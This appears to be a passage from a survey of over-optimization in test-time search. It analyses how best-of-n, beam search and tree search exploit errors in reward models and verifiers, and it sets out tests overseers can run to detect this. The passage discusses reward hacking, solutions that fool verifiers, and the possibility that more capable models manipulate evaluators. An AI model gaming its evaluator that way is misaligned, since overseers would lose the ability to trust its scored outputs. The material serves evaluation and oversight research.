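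*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* turns selection inflation into a limit on the number of options worth comparing. Its model has one right option and n − 1 wrong ones. The right option is better by a gap Δ, and every score has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The best wrong option benefits from being the luckiest of n − 1, which is worth about σ√(2 log(n − 1)), while the right option gets only one draw. This bonus cancels the gap when the pool reaches

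n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 91 |
| 4 | about 3,000 |

Halving the noise can thus raise the limit from 8 options to about 3,000, so the paper recommends improving the evaluator before widening the search. Its own beam search, which has a width of 4 and 16 candidates per step, needs a Δ/σ of about 2.3.

The paper predicts that search beyond n̂ will degrade performance, but its model supports a weaker claim. n̂ approximates the number of options at which the best wrong option's expected score reaches the right option's. The true number is higher because σ√(2 log n) is an overestimate. When Δ/σ is 2, the formula gives 8.4 options, but the exact crossing is at about 28.

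Past the crossing, a wrong option is expected to win, but the evaluator can still do better than a random pick. With a Δ/σ of 2, the right option wins about 71% of the time in a pool of 8 and about 32% in a pool of 100, compared with 12.5% and 1% for a random pick.

Most of the drop from 71% to 32% comes from assuming that the pool contains only one right option at every size. A generator that is right 10% of the time would supply about 10 right answers in a pool of 100 and 100 in a pool of 1,000. The highest-scoring right answer then also benefits from luck. The wrong answers' advantage from selection shrinks from about 0.93σ to 0.70σ between those two pool sizes, so more search keeps helping. The paper acknowledges that extra right answers make search safer and describes its limit as conservative. I would use n̂ as a budget below which selection inflation is unlikely to be a problem, not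 as the point where harm begins.

The paper's experiments don't test the formula independently either, because the researchers did not measure Δ and σ. They inferred which side of the limit each scorer was on from whether wider beams helped. Someone with labelled problems could estimate Δ/σ from how far apart the scores of right and wrong answers are. The researchers also suggest a pilot that takes little compute, comparing beam widths of 1 and 2.

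### Search as distance from the generator

The number of samples describes how hard best-of-n pushes against an evaluator, but not how hard other methods push, such as reinforcement learning. Researchers therefore often use the *KL divergence*, which measures how far a system's outputs have moved from what the generator would produce alone. If the generator produces an output y with probability p(y) and the full system returns it with probability q(y), then

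KL = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)).

The KL divergence is the average, over the system's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the search has made each one. It is zero if the search changes nothing.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the generator is log n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation replaces each output with its rank u among everything the generator might produce, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The rank of one sample is uniform between 0 and 1, while the highest rank among n samples has density n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that density, taken over the highest rank, is log n − (n − 1)/n. This comes to 0.19 for 2 samples, 1.8 for 16 and 5.9 for 1,000. When n is large, doubling it adds only about 0.7.

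*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, which can be lower. In the paper's simplest example, the generator has two equally likely outputs. Search can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include repeats. This is a reasonable assumption for essays but not for multiple-choice answers or chess moves, where the formula can greatly exaggerate how much the search has changed the distribution of outputs.

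A small divergence also doesn't guarantee safety. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a system can reach an arbitrarily high average score at almost zero divergence while being no better than the generator. The high average comes from rare, extremely overrated outputs. Best-of-n seems less exposed to this failure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of score distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones, the average best-of-n score can grow no faster than a power of log n. This limits score inflation but doesn't show that true quality improves.

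### How much search the training data can support

An evaluator trained on very few comparisons presumably can't guide a very large search. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how the useful amount of search depends on the amount of data. In their model, the true quality of responses is Gaussian with standard deviation s, and the system's gain over the generator has two ceilings:

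- With a KL divergence of at most K, the gain can't exceed s√(2K), even if the system knows the true quality of every response.
- With M comparisons, the gain can't exceed s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and in this model they reveal nothing about the rest.

The lower of the two ceilings applies, so the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). For best-of-n, K is close to log n, so the ceilings meet when the number of samples is roughly proportional to the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). Searching less than this forgoes some of the achievable gain, while searching more risks over-optimization.

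The data ceiling is a very loose guide to a search budget. A well-chosen set of comparisons can provably support a gain of about s√(2 log(p√(2M))), which is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling, but a small difference in gain corresponds to a huge difference in budget. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, that gain corresponds to searching about 775 options, and the ceiling to about 600,000. The model also treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalise to similar responses.

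The experiments are more informative about the general trend. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference judge. They trained evaluators with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences between responses that a 4-billion-parameter generator had written to 1,000 prompts, varying the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gain in the judge's score at any budget.

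For the smallest evaluator, a curve based on √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. A curve based on √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The returns to data therefore diminish very quickly. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%. The pattern also held for the larger evaluators, when an idealised version of reinforcement learning replaced best-of-n, and when noise changed about a third of the preference labels.

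The exact form of the curve is less certain. For the smallest evaluator, log M fits almost as well as √(log M), explaining 99.0% of the variation, and it fits slightly better than √(log M) when the labels are noisy. For the two larger evaluators with clean labels, √(log M) fits better in the tests.

The experiments also varied M while choosing the best budget each time, so they mainly test the dependence on data rather than the full two-part law. Finding that budget required the judge's scores on the test prompts, so an operator without a reference judge would have to guess it and might gain less. The judge is also a reward model, so it may share some blind spots with the evaluators that learned from it.

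### A defence of best-of-n

Whether best-of-n is a good method also depends on how one measures success. Huang and colleagues found it suboptimal for maximising average true quality, given an evaluator with a small average squared error. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that people usually train and test reward models on comparisons, so a numerical true quality may not exist. They instead measure the *win rate*, which is how often the system's answer beats a fresh answer from the generator, with ties counting as half a win.

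Let ε measure how often the evaluator and the true ranking disagree about two random answers from the generator. Sriraman and Block prove that the shortfall of best-of-n against an ideal system is at most about

n·ε·log(1/ε) + (a coverage term that shrinks as n grows).

The coverage term is large when the generator rarely produces the answers that the ideal system would give. The other term measures how much the search exploits the evaluator's mistakes. Best-of-n can make any answer at most n times as likely as it was under the generator, so it can increase their influence by at most a factor of n. When n is chosen optimally, no other method that only samples and scores answers can beat best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

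This supports using best-of-n if n is chosen well, but the guarantee soon becomes uninformative as n grows. If we ignore the unknown constant, the exploitation term reaches 1 at about 22 samples when the evaluator gets 1% of pairs wrong. A shortfall in win rate can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing beyond that point. With 20% of pairs wrong, this happens by the fourth sample. Typical performance may be much better than this worst case, as it is in the Gaussian example.

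Sriraman and Block also offer a variant in which the system draws n answers and returns a random one from the top n/m by score, for a fixed m. With 1,000 answers and m = 20, it picks randomly among the best 50. The exploitation term depends on m instead of n, so drawing more answers doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as the same loss. That may be fine for choosing between two drafts of an email. For an overseer worried about rare but severe failures, average true quality is closer to what matters. The earlier criticism of best-of-n still holds on that measure.

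### Errors that build up step by step

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) select candidates repeatedly, so the pool can get worse during the search even if the evaluator's noise is well behaved.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse this for process reward models (PRMs). They call a partial solution *viable* if some continuation reaches the right answer. The simplest search keeps only the top-scored partial solution at each step, so it fails as soon as it picks a non-viable one.

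Their theorem puts a lower bound on the chance of failure at each step. The step fails if the generator produces no viable continuation. It also fails if every viable continuation scores below some cutoff while at least one non-viable continuation scores above it. A larger pool reduces the first risk, but it also adds non-viable continuations that might get a lucky score. If the chance of failure at step t is at least δ_t, the chance of staying viable to the end is at most

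(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)…(1 − δ_T).

Suppose each step offers 16 continuations, of which 4 are viable, and the viable ones are better by twice the standard deviation of the noise. The theorem's bound gives a failure rate of at least 1.8% per step, so at most about 70% of searches stay viable for 20 steps. The exact failure rate in this example is about 6% per step, so only about 29% of searches stay viable that long.

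Such a search is still better than no search. Without the evaluator, each step would be a random choice, viable only a quarter of the time, and the search would almost never stay viable for 20 steps. The evaluator's help compounds over the steps just as its errors do. The theorem shows that an overseer can't judge a step-by-step search from its accuracy on single steps.

Keeping more partial solutions helps. With a beam width of 4, the search discards every viable continuation only if at least four non-viable ones outscore them all. Joo and Klabjan show that keeping more partial solutions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and they propose a search that favours diverse candidates.

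Some of their assumptions may not hold in practice. They assume that the noise on different candidates is independent, but similar partial solutions probably get similar errors. They also treat a non-viable step as irreversible. A language model can sometimes notice a mistake and correct it later, so a partial solution that contains an error may still be viable.

### When deeper search chooses worse

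In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl studied a related problem in artificial games where looking further ahead with minimax led to worse moves, an effect called *lookahead pathology*.

*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 1985) describes one such game, devised by Pearl. A square board is filled randomly with 1s and 0s. One player cuts it vertically into equal strips and keeps one, then the other cuts that strip horizontally and keeps one piece. They continue until one square is left, and the player who cuts horizontally wins if it holds a 1. A natural evaluator counts the 1s on the remaining board. Nau showed that this count is fairly accurate and gets more accurate as the board shrinks. Even so, deeper search led to worse moves on large enough boards.

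Minimax treats estimates as if they were exact. Each layer of the search takes the maximum or minimum of noisy scores, which adds error. Searching deeper helps only if the evaluator's accuracy improves enough at deeper positions to offset this error. Pearl calculated that it would have to improve by more than 50% with every extra level, which most evaluators don't achieve.

Yet deeper search clearly helps in chess. Nau argued that this is because neighbouring positions in chess tend to have similar values, unlike those in the artificial games. Pearl pointed to *traps*, positions where the game ends early. A trap has an exact score, and a deeper search reaches more traps, which offsets the error that each extra layer adds.

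Abramson tested Pearl's explanation by changing only the evaluator in the board-splitting game. The new version recognised some forced wins, such as a complete row of 1s, and otherwise counted 1s as before. It removed the pathology in every tested case where the original evaluator had shown it. It also helped on a smaller board without pathology. There, a player with deep lookahead won 90 games out of 100 against a player who saw only the next move, compared with 66 using the original evaluator. This suggests that exact checks inside a search, such as a test of whether a partial program runs, may let the search go deeper before errors make its decisions worse, as well as correcting individual scores.

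Nau and colleagues later concluded that pathology is worst when a game has many moves per position and little similarity between neighbouring positions, and the evaluator gives only a few distinct scores. They found it in some parts of chess, although it isn't widespread in real games.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether MCTS has the same problem. They built artificial games with an adjustable *critical rate*, the probability that a move other than the designated best one turns a won position into a lost one. For each setting, they generated 500 games and ran searches of 10 to 100,000 iterations. They drew the evaluator's scores from the distribution of Stockfish's scores for won and lost chess positions.

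When the critical rate was 1, so that only one move preserved the win, longer searches led to worse moves regardless of the other settings. At 0.9, this happened mainly in games with many moves per position and in searches that explored widely. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

Pathology can come from the search rather than the evaluator. Standard MCTS values a move by averaging the results of everything it has explored after that move. If it explores too evenly, replies that no sensible opponent would choose count as much as good ones. Deep in these games, the share of winning positions is nearly the same after a good move as after a bad one, so the averages stop distinguishing between them. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this can happen even with a perfect evaluator. Their proof assumes an extreme amount of exploration, but in their experiments pathology often appeared with much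 less. In such cases, changing how the search explores or combines scores might fix the system, but replacing the evaluator would not.

They also estimated critical rates in real chess, using deep Stockfish searches in place of the unknown true values. The rate was above 0.9 in about 40 to 50% of the sampled positions. This probably overstates the danger, because the method ignores draws and counts a tiny advantage as a win. Chess also mixes very unforgiving positions with very forgiving ones, while each artificial game has the same critical rate throughout.

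It is hard to tell in advance whether a new application will behave more like chess or the board-splitting game. Nguyen and Ramanujan therefore recommend plotting decision quality against the amount of search in that application before deploying it widely.

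## Measuring exploitation by raising the search budget

Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting decision quality against the amount of search, which is the most direct way to find out whether a system over-optimizes. This requires a reference judge, but no assumptions about how the evaluator's errors are distributed.

### How to run the test

For best-of-n, an overseer can run the test like this:

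1. Fix the generator, its sampling settings, the evaluator and the selection rule as the deployed system uses them.
2. Generate one large pool of answers to each test problem, at least as large as the biggest budget of interest.
3. Score every answer with both the evaluator and the reference judge.
4. For budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, work out the winning answer's average score from the evaluator and from the judge.
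5. Plot both averages against the budget on a logarithmic scale, along with coverage and the accuracy of a majority vote.
6. Find the budget where the judge's curve peaks, then check on fresh problems that larger budgets really do worse.

One pool is enough for the whole curve. Rank its K answers from the lowest evaluator score to the highest, and let r_j be the judge's score for the answer at rank j. That answer wins a random draw of n answers if the draw includes it and the other n − 1 all rank below it. The winner's average judge score is therefore

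Σ r_j · C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(K, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a pool has five answers which, from the lowest score to the highest, are wrong, wrong, right, right and wrong. Accuracy is 40% with one draw, 50% with two, 40% with three, 20% with four and 0% with five.

This shortcut doesn't work for beam search or Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The scores affect what the generator writes, so each budget needs a new run.

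As the search budget grows, the gap between the evaluator's scores and the judge's normally widens, because choosing the candidate with the highest evaluator score tends to pick one the evaluator overrated. The warning sign of exploitation is that the judge's scores level off or fall while the evaluator's keep rising.

The result is little guide to budgets larger than the pool. *Whether or Where?* proves that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change accuracy at budget n by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n. If an evaluator is unreliable only in its top 0.1% of scores, this limit is about 3 percentage points at 32 samples and 63 points at 1,000. A test with 32 samples could therefore easily miss a defect that would greatly reduce accuracy in a search over 1,000.

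Noise can also create a false peak. The peak is the highest of several noisy points, so the drop after it tends to look larger than it is. *Whether or Where?* counts a decline only if its confidence interval, widened to allow for choosing the peak after seeing the data, excludes zero. One reward model in the study lost 2.3 points after its peak, but the interval ran from a gain of 0.3 to a loss of 4.8, so the decline didn't count.

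### Choosing the judge, the metric and the problems

For maths and code, the usual judge is an answer key or a set of test cases. For essays or advice, it has to be people or a larger reward model. It is practical to score thousands of answers with a larger reward model, but that model may share the evaluator's errors. If it does, both the evaluator's and the judge's scores can keep rising on answers that people would dislike. A sensible precaution is to have people read the answers selected at the largest search budget, where exploitation is most likely.

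The right metric depends on how people will use the output. If the system returns one answer, the metric should be that answer's accuracy or average quality. Coverage is appropriate only if something reliable, such as a proof checker, can later pick out the correct candidate. Coverage is especially misleading for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options reaches 90% coverage after eight tries. Where quality is a matter of preference, a win rate may make more sense.

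Some systems need more than one curve. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies best-of-n to models that control robots, and also finds that larger budgets favour candidates with over-optimistic scores. It tracks safe task completion separately from episodes in which the robot violates a constraint. When the researchers softened the selection rule, no single setting was best on both measures for every type of evaluator error, which an average of the two measures would have hidden.

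The test problems should vary in difficulty and include some unlike the evaluator's training data. It's best to plot each group separately, since gains on one group can hide losses on another.

The format of the evaluator's input can affect whether accuracy falls as the search budget grows. In *Whether or Where?*, an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Tulu-3 scored 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems. With the question and answer in their usual format, accuracy peaked at 64 samples and showed no clear decline. When the model received only the answers, accuracy peaked at 4 samples and had fallen by 6 points at 256. The researchers suspect that the change to the chat template caused the drop. The missing question doesn't seem to be the cause, because replacing it with a placeholder led to no clear decline. An overseer should therefore run the test with the deployed system's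 exact chat template.

### The first measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran an early and influential version of this test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference judge, and trained evaluators with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its comparisons between pairs of answers to the same prompt. In the main experiment, they trained each evaluator on 90,000 comparisons, then used it to pick the highest-scoring of n answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter generator.

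As n grew, the judge's score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of search by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the generator, and found that a simple curve fitted the results:

R(d) = d(α − βd).

R is the gain in the judge's score over the generator's average answer. The constant α sets how quickly search helps at first, and β sets how quickly the losses build up. Both depend on the evaluator.

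The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is four times β, for example, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples. The gain disappears at d = 4, which takes about 24 million samples. Best-of-n can be well past its best budget and still beat a single sample, so comparing it only with a single sample would not reveal the decline.

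Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000. They advise against using KL divergence to compare different search methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the generator than best-of-n for the same improvement.

Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because heavy search finds answers unlike those in the evaluator's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the evaluator may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. Independent Gaussian noise can't explain the decline.

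Larger evaluators reached higher peaks, and both constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, evaluators of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data gave a substantial improvement, but going over the same data four times made no difference.

The generator's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from search than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with, but the judge's score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The comparison included only these two sizes.

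The experiment probably understates the problem in real systems. The judge supplied the training labels, so the experiment could reveal only failures to learn the judge's preferences. Human labels can also differ from what the designers want, for example when people choose an answer that merely looks right. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and that the pattern may break down for more capable ones.

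In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues checked solutions against real answer keys and found that performance declined beyond 400 samples. They suggested that a larger search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They also tried a majority vote among the top-scored solutions. With 100 samples, it was best to let only the top three to five vote, but with 3,200 samples the best number was about 30. So in a very large pool, agreement among the solutions near the top was a better guide than the single highest score.

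### Guided search compared with plain sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) ran the test on beam search. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and on MATH (competition problems). They then trained copies of the generators as evaluators, some as value models and others as process reward models (PRMs).

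At each step, the search kept b partial solutions out of 8b candidates, so it ended with b finished solutions. Yu and colleagues compared its coverage with that of b independent samples, for b from 1 to 32, and averaged three runs.

On GSM8K, PRM-guided search was more than 20 points ahead of plain sampling when each produced one solution. By the time each had produced 16, search had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, plain sampling overtook search with a value model at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

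The table shows search's lead over plain sampling on MATH, in percentage points of coverage, with DeepSeekMath as the generator. Level 5 is the hardest. In the "unfamiliar" rows, the models had not trained on problems of that level.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
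| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search fell behind most on hard and unfamiliar problems, where people would most want it to help. The PRMs did worse than the value models, perhaps because their public training data was noisy and lacked some labels.

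To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues completed every partial solution 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH. They called a partial solution viable if any of its completions reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to the generator if some step offered no viable candidate, and to the evaluator if viable candidates existed but the search discarded all of them. In searches guided by a value model, they attributed 77% to 89% of failures to the evaluator, depending on the generator and problem set.

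Whether this counts against guided search depends on the application. In theorem proving, 80% coverage from 32 independent samples is valuable because a proof checker can find the correct one. A system that must return one answer still needs something to choose among the 32, which may well be the same flawed evaluator. Coverage also favours plain sampling because its solutions are independent, whereas beam search solutions often share their early steps. Even a good evaluator would reduce variety in this way. Guided search can also fall behind plain sampling without getting worse as the budget grows, since coverage can rise under both methods.

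A second experiment is better evidence of exploitation. Yu and colleagues kept the number of finished solutions at eight and increased only the number of candidates at each step. Coverage did not improve, and in some cases it fell. The number of finished solutions can't explain this result, so the likely cause is that the evaluator made worse choices from larger pools.

The study didn't vary the size of the evaluators or of their training sets, so larger evaluators or ones trained on more data might do better. The title of the journal version, *On the Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Beam Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), refers more narrowly to beam search, the only kind of guided search the study tested.

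Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured final-answer accuracy instead, and tried more search methods. They used a 7-billion-parameter generator specialised in maths and a PRM of the same size on 23 problem sets. Best-of-8, using the PRM's score for the last step, averaged 72.7%. Beam search got at most 71.9% and MCTS 71.2%. These differences were not statistically significant, so neither tree search method showed a clear benefit, even though both generated considerably more text.

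The simplest method, which keeps only the top-scored step each time, provides a small test of raising the search budget. Increasing the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 changed its accuracy from 71.6% to 71.2%. At least one of eight independent samples was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the generator often produced correct solutions that the PRM failed to rank first.

The PRM was less reliable early in a solution, which affects beam search more than best-of-n. The correlation between its score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end but 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also lower on problem sets that the PRM hadn't been trained on.

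A much larger evaluator may reverse the ranking, but perhaps not by much. With 72-billion-parameter evaluators, Zhang and colleagues found that choosing among eight candidates at each step did slightly better than choosing among eight finished answers. They compared the methods only at this budget, so the result doesn't show how much larger the search could get.

### Evaluators that do worse in larger pools

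In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined why accuracy lags behind coverage by counting how often a larger pool of samples made the system replace a right answer with a wrong one. These switches became more common as the number of samples grew, and were more common with reward models than with majority voting. A full audit would also count switches from wrong to right, because a larger search can make more harmful switches and still improve overall accuracy.

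Li and colleagues also found that the highest-scoring wrong answer was usually rare, appearing fewer than five times in the pool. They argue that reward models learn from a limited range of answers and often misjudge unusual ones. That is plausible, but many wrong answers are rare anyway, so some rare ones would score highest even without this bias. A more informative test would compare how often the highest-scoring wrong answer is rare with the share of all wrong samples that have rare answers.

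Compared with majority voting, best-of-32 did worse on easy problems and better on hard ones. Yu and colleagues used a different baseline, which may explain why their results seem to contradict this. On a hard problem the most common answer is often wrong, so a mediocre evaluator can beat majority voting, but matching coverage is much harder.

The 2026 results are mixed. *Whether or Where?* tested four reward models on GSM8K and competition maths, with up to 256 answers per problem, and none showed a clear decline with normal input. But *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that standard best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls as n increases. Good results on one set of problems therefore don't guarantee good results with a different generator and evaluator.

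*Whether or Where?* also examined 13 reward models on five tasks, using public data with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was better than the pool as a whole. The other six were all in programming. One reward model's accuracy peaked at 2 samples and had dropped by 5.9 points at 32. Three others did worse as soon as they had more than one program to choose from. One of these was Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters and lost 7.6 points of accuracy, so even a very large evaluator can fail at small budgets.

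*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* uses a much larger search, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Six reward models from near the top of a 2025 benchmark scored every answer. Best-of-n often improved more slowly than coverage, levelled off or declined. Right answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and this combination makes very large searches risky. One exception was a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model. In *Whether or Where?*, results with a Skywork model of the same size also kept improving up to 256 samples. Evaluators of similar size can evidently differ a lot in how far the search can grow before results stop improving.

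### When a larger pool makes judging easier

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) found the opposite pattern. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 answers to each question and check each answer up to 50 times. For each check, the model rewrote the answer as a formal proof and looked for errors. Each answer's score was the average of its verdicts. If the top few scores were close, the model compared those answers in pairs. The table shows how many questions each method got right.

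| Questions | Single answer | Majority vote of 200 | Best-scored of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench maths (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

Part of the gain came from higher coverage. To separate this from the quality of the choices, Zhao and colleagues looked only at questions with at least one correct answer in the pool. Accuracy on these questions rose as the pool grew, though it might be expected to fall. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer with clear and rigorous reasoning, which is easier to verify.

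On one AIME question, only one of the 200 answers was correct, while 124 were the same wrong answer. The correct answer scored 98%, and none of the 124 scored above 36%. Here the rare, high-scoring answer was right, although Li and colleagues found that such answers were a common source of mistakes. Without a reference judge, an overseer couldn't tell whether such an answer was correct or a mistake.

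Several differences may explain why Zhao and colleagues got better results. Their evaluator was a large general-purpose model that reasoned about each answer. Averaging 50 verdicts per answer reduced the noise, but could take 10,000 checks per question, far more than a system with a small, fast evaluator would use. The evaluator also judged only finished answers, and the pool held at most 200 of them, compared with 10,000 in *Tail Competition*.

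To reduce noise, the analysis of larger pools left out every question that a majority vote of 200 got right. This may have removed the cases where the evaluator was most likely to do harm, since Li and colleagues found that reward models did worse than voting on easy questions. On the full MATH set, the checks alone got 457 questions right, 3 fewer than the vote, and the method came out ahead only when pairwise comparisons were added. All the totals come from single runs, and the AIME set had only 15 questions.

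These results show that a larger pool doesn't always make evaluation harder. They are weaker evidence about small evaluators, which can't check each answer as thoroughly.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Grading against an answer key can overrate a solution even when every answer in the key is correct. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning in solutions with the right final answer. Some solutions skipped essential steps or relied on unjustified assumptions. Others had errors that didn't change the final answer. In one, the model needed the whole-number part of a sum. It calculated the sum as 3.32 instead of about 3.85, but the whole-number part is 3 either way, so it got full marks. In another solution, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model listed the steps it would take, did none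 of the calculations and then gave the correct answer.

Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy by answer key and by human review for search budgets of up to 256. Both generally rose with more search, but the gap between them remained. More search produced more valid solutions without eliminating the flawed ones. Flawed solutions were more common on harder problems, and general-purpose generators produced more of them than generators specialised in maths.

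This problem affected coverage most, because coverage requires only one right answer, and more samples make it more likely that at least one will reach that answer by a bad argument. On AIME problems graded by the answer key, coverage was far above best-of-n accuracy, but the gap was considerably smaller after human review. Some of what looks like poor selection may therefore be an evaluator correctly rejecting a bad argument. Cobbe and colleagues show an example in which their verifier gave a low score to a solution that had faulty reasoning but the right final answer, so the low score counted as a mistake under the answer key.

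The failure analysis by Yu and colleagues has the same problem. They counted a partial solution as viable if any of up to 16 completions reached the right answer, so a lucky completion could make a hopeless one look viable. The share of failures due to the evaluator may therefore be somewhat lower than the reported 77% to 89%.

Using another language model to check the reasoning isn't yet dependable. Wang and colleagues tested three models, including GPT-4o, on 453 labelled solutions, and none reliably detected the flawed ones. Newer models may do better, but an overseer would need to test them against human reviewers first.

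Where the reasoning matters, people should review a sample of winning solutions at both small and large budgets. Suppose accuracy against the answer key rises from 50% to 60%, but reviewers find flaws in 10% of the winning solutions marked correct at the small budget and 30% at the large one. The share of sound solutions has then fallen from 45% to 42%.

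## Testing the evaluator alone on fixed examples

Raising the search budget tests the generator, the evaluator and the selection rule together. To test the evaluator alone, an overseer can have it score a fixed set of examples whose right answers are known. This takes much less work, and any mistakes in the scores come from the evaluator.

### Pairs, marked errors and controlled edits

The simplest test item is a pair of answers to the same question, one better than the other. The evaluator passes if it gives the better answer the higher score, so guessing gets 50%. Only the order counts, so the test can compare evaluators that score on different scales. A list with one good answer and several bad ones is closer to best-of-n, because the good answer has to outscore all the others. An evaluator that gets 90% of pairs right would pass only 73% of lists with three bad answers, if its errors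 were independent.

For process reward models (PRMs), the usual item is a solution in which people have marked the first wrong step. The evaluator has to find that step, or report that there is no error. As Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, explain, the test stops at the first error because it is often unclear whether a later step that relies on a wrong result is itself wrong. If a is the accuracy on flawed solutions and b the accuracy on flawless ones, the usual score is their harmonic mean:

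F1 = 2ab/(a + b).

An evaluator that never reports an error has 100% accuracy on flawless solutions and 0% on flawed ones. Its F1 is therefore zero, while a plain average of the two accuracies would be 50%.

A controlled edit changes one thing about an answer. Some edits should lower the score, such as deleting a step that the argument needs. Others should make little difference, such as deleting a sentence that repeats the question. If the score moves when it shouldn't, the cause is usually clear. It would be harder to find by comparing two separately written answers, because they differ in many ways.

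### The main test sets

*RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real users. It covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In the first five areas, the evaluator has to pick the one good answer out of four. The ties section uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The evaluator should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

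*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests helpfulness in 37 kinds of situation and harmlessness in 12, using both pairs and lists of responses. GPT-4 supplied the labels, which in a sample agreed with human annotators on only 75% of helpfulness pairs and 78% of harmlessness pairs. Small differences between evaluators' scores may therefore mean little. GPT-4o scored highest, perhaps partly because a related model supplied the labels.

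*ProcessBench* (2024) consists of 3,400 solutions to maths problems, from grade-school to olympiad level, in which experts marked the first error. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% had a wrong step in the easiest set and 51.8% in the hardest.

PRMBench tests which kinds of error a PRM can detect. Language models inserted errors of specified types into solutions, and people checked the results. The errors concern simplicity (such as redundant or circular steps), soundness (such as false or inconsistent steps) and sensitivity (such as missing conditions).

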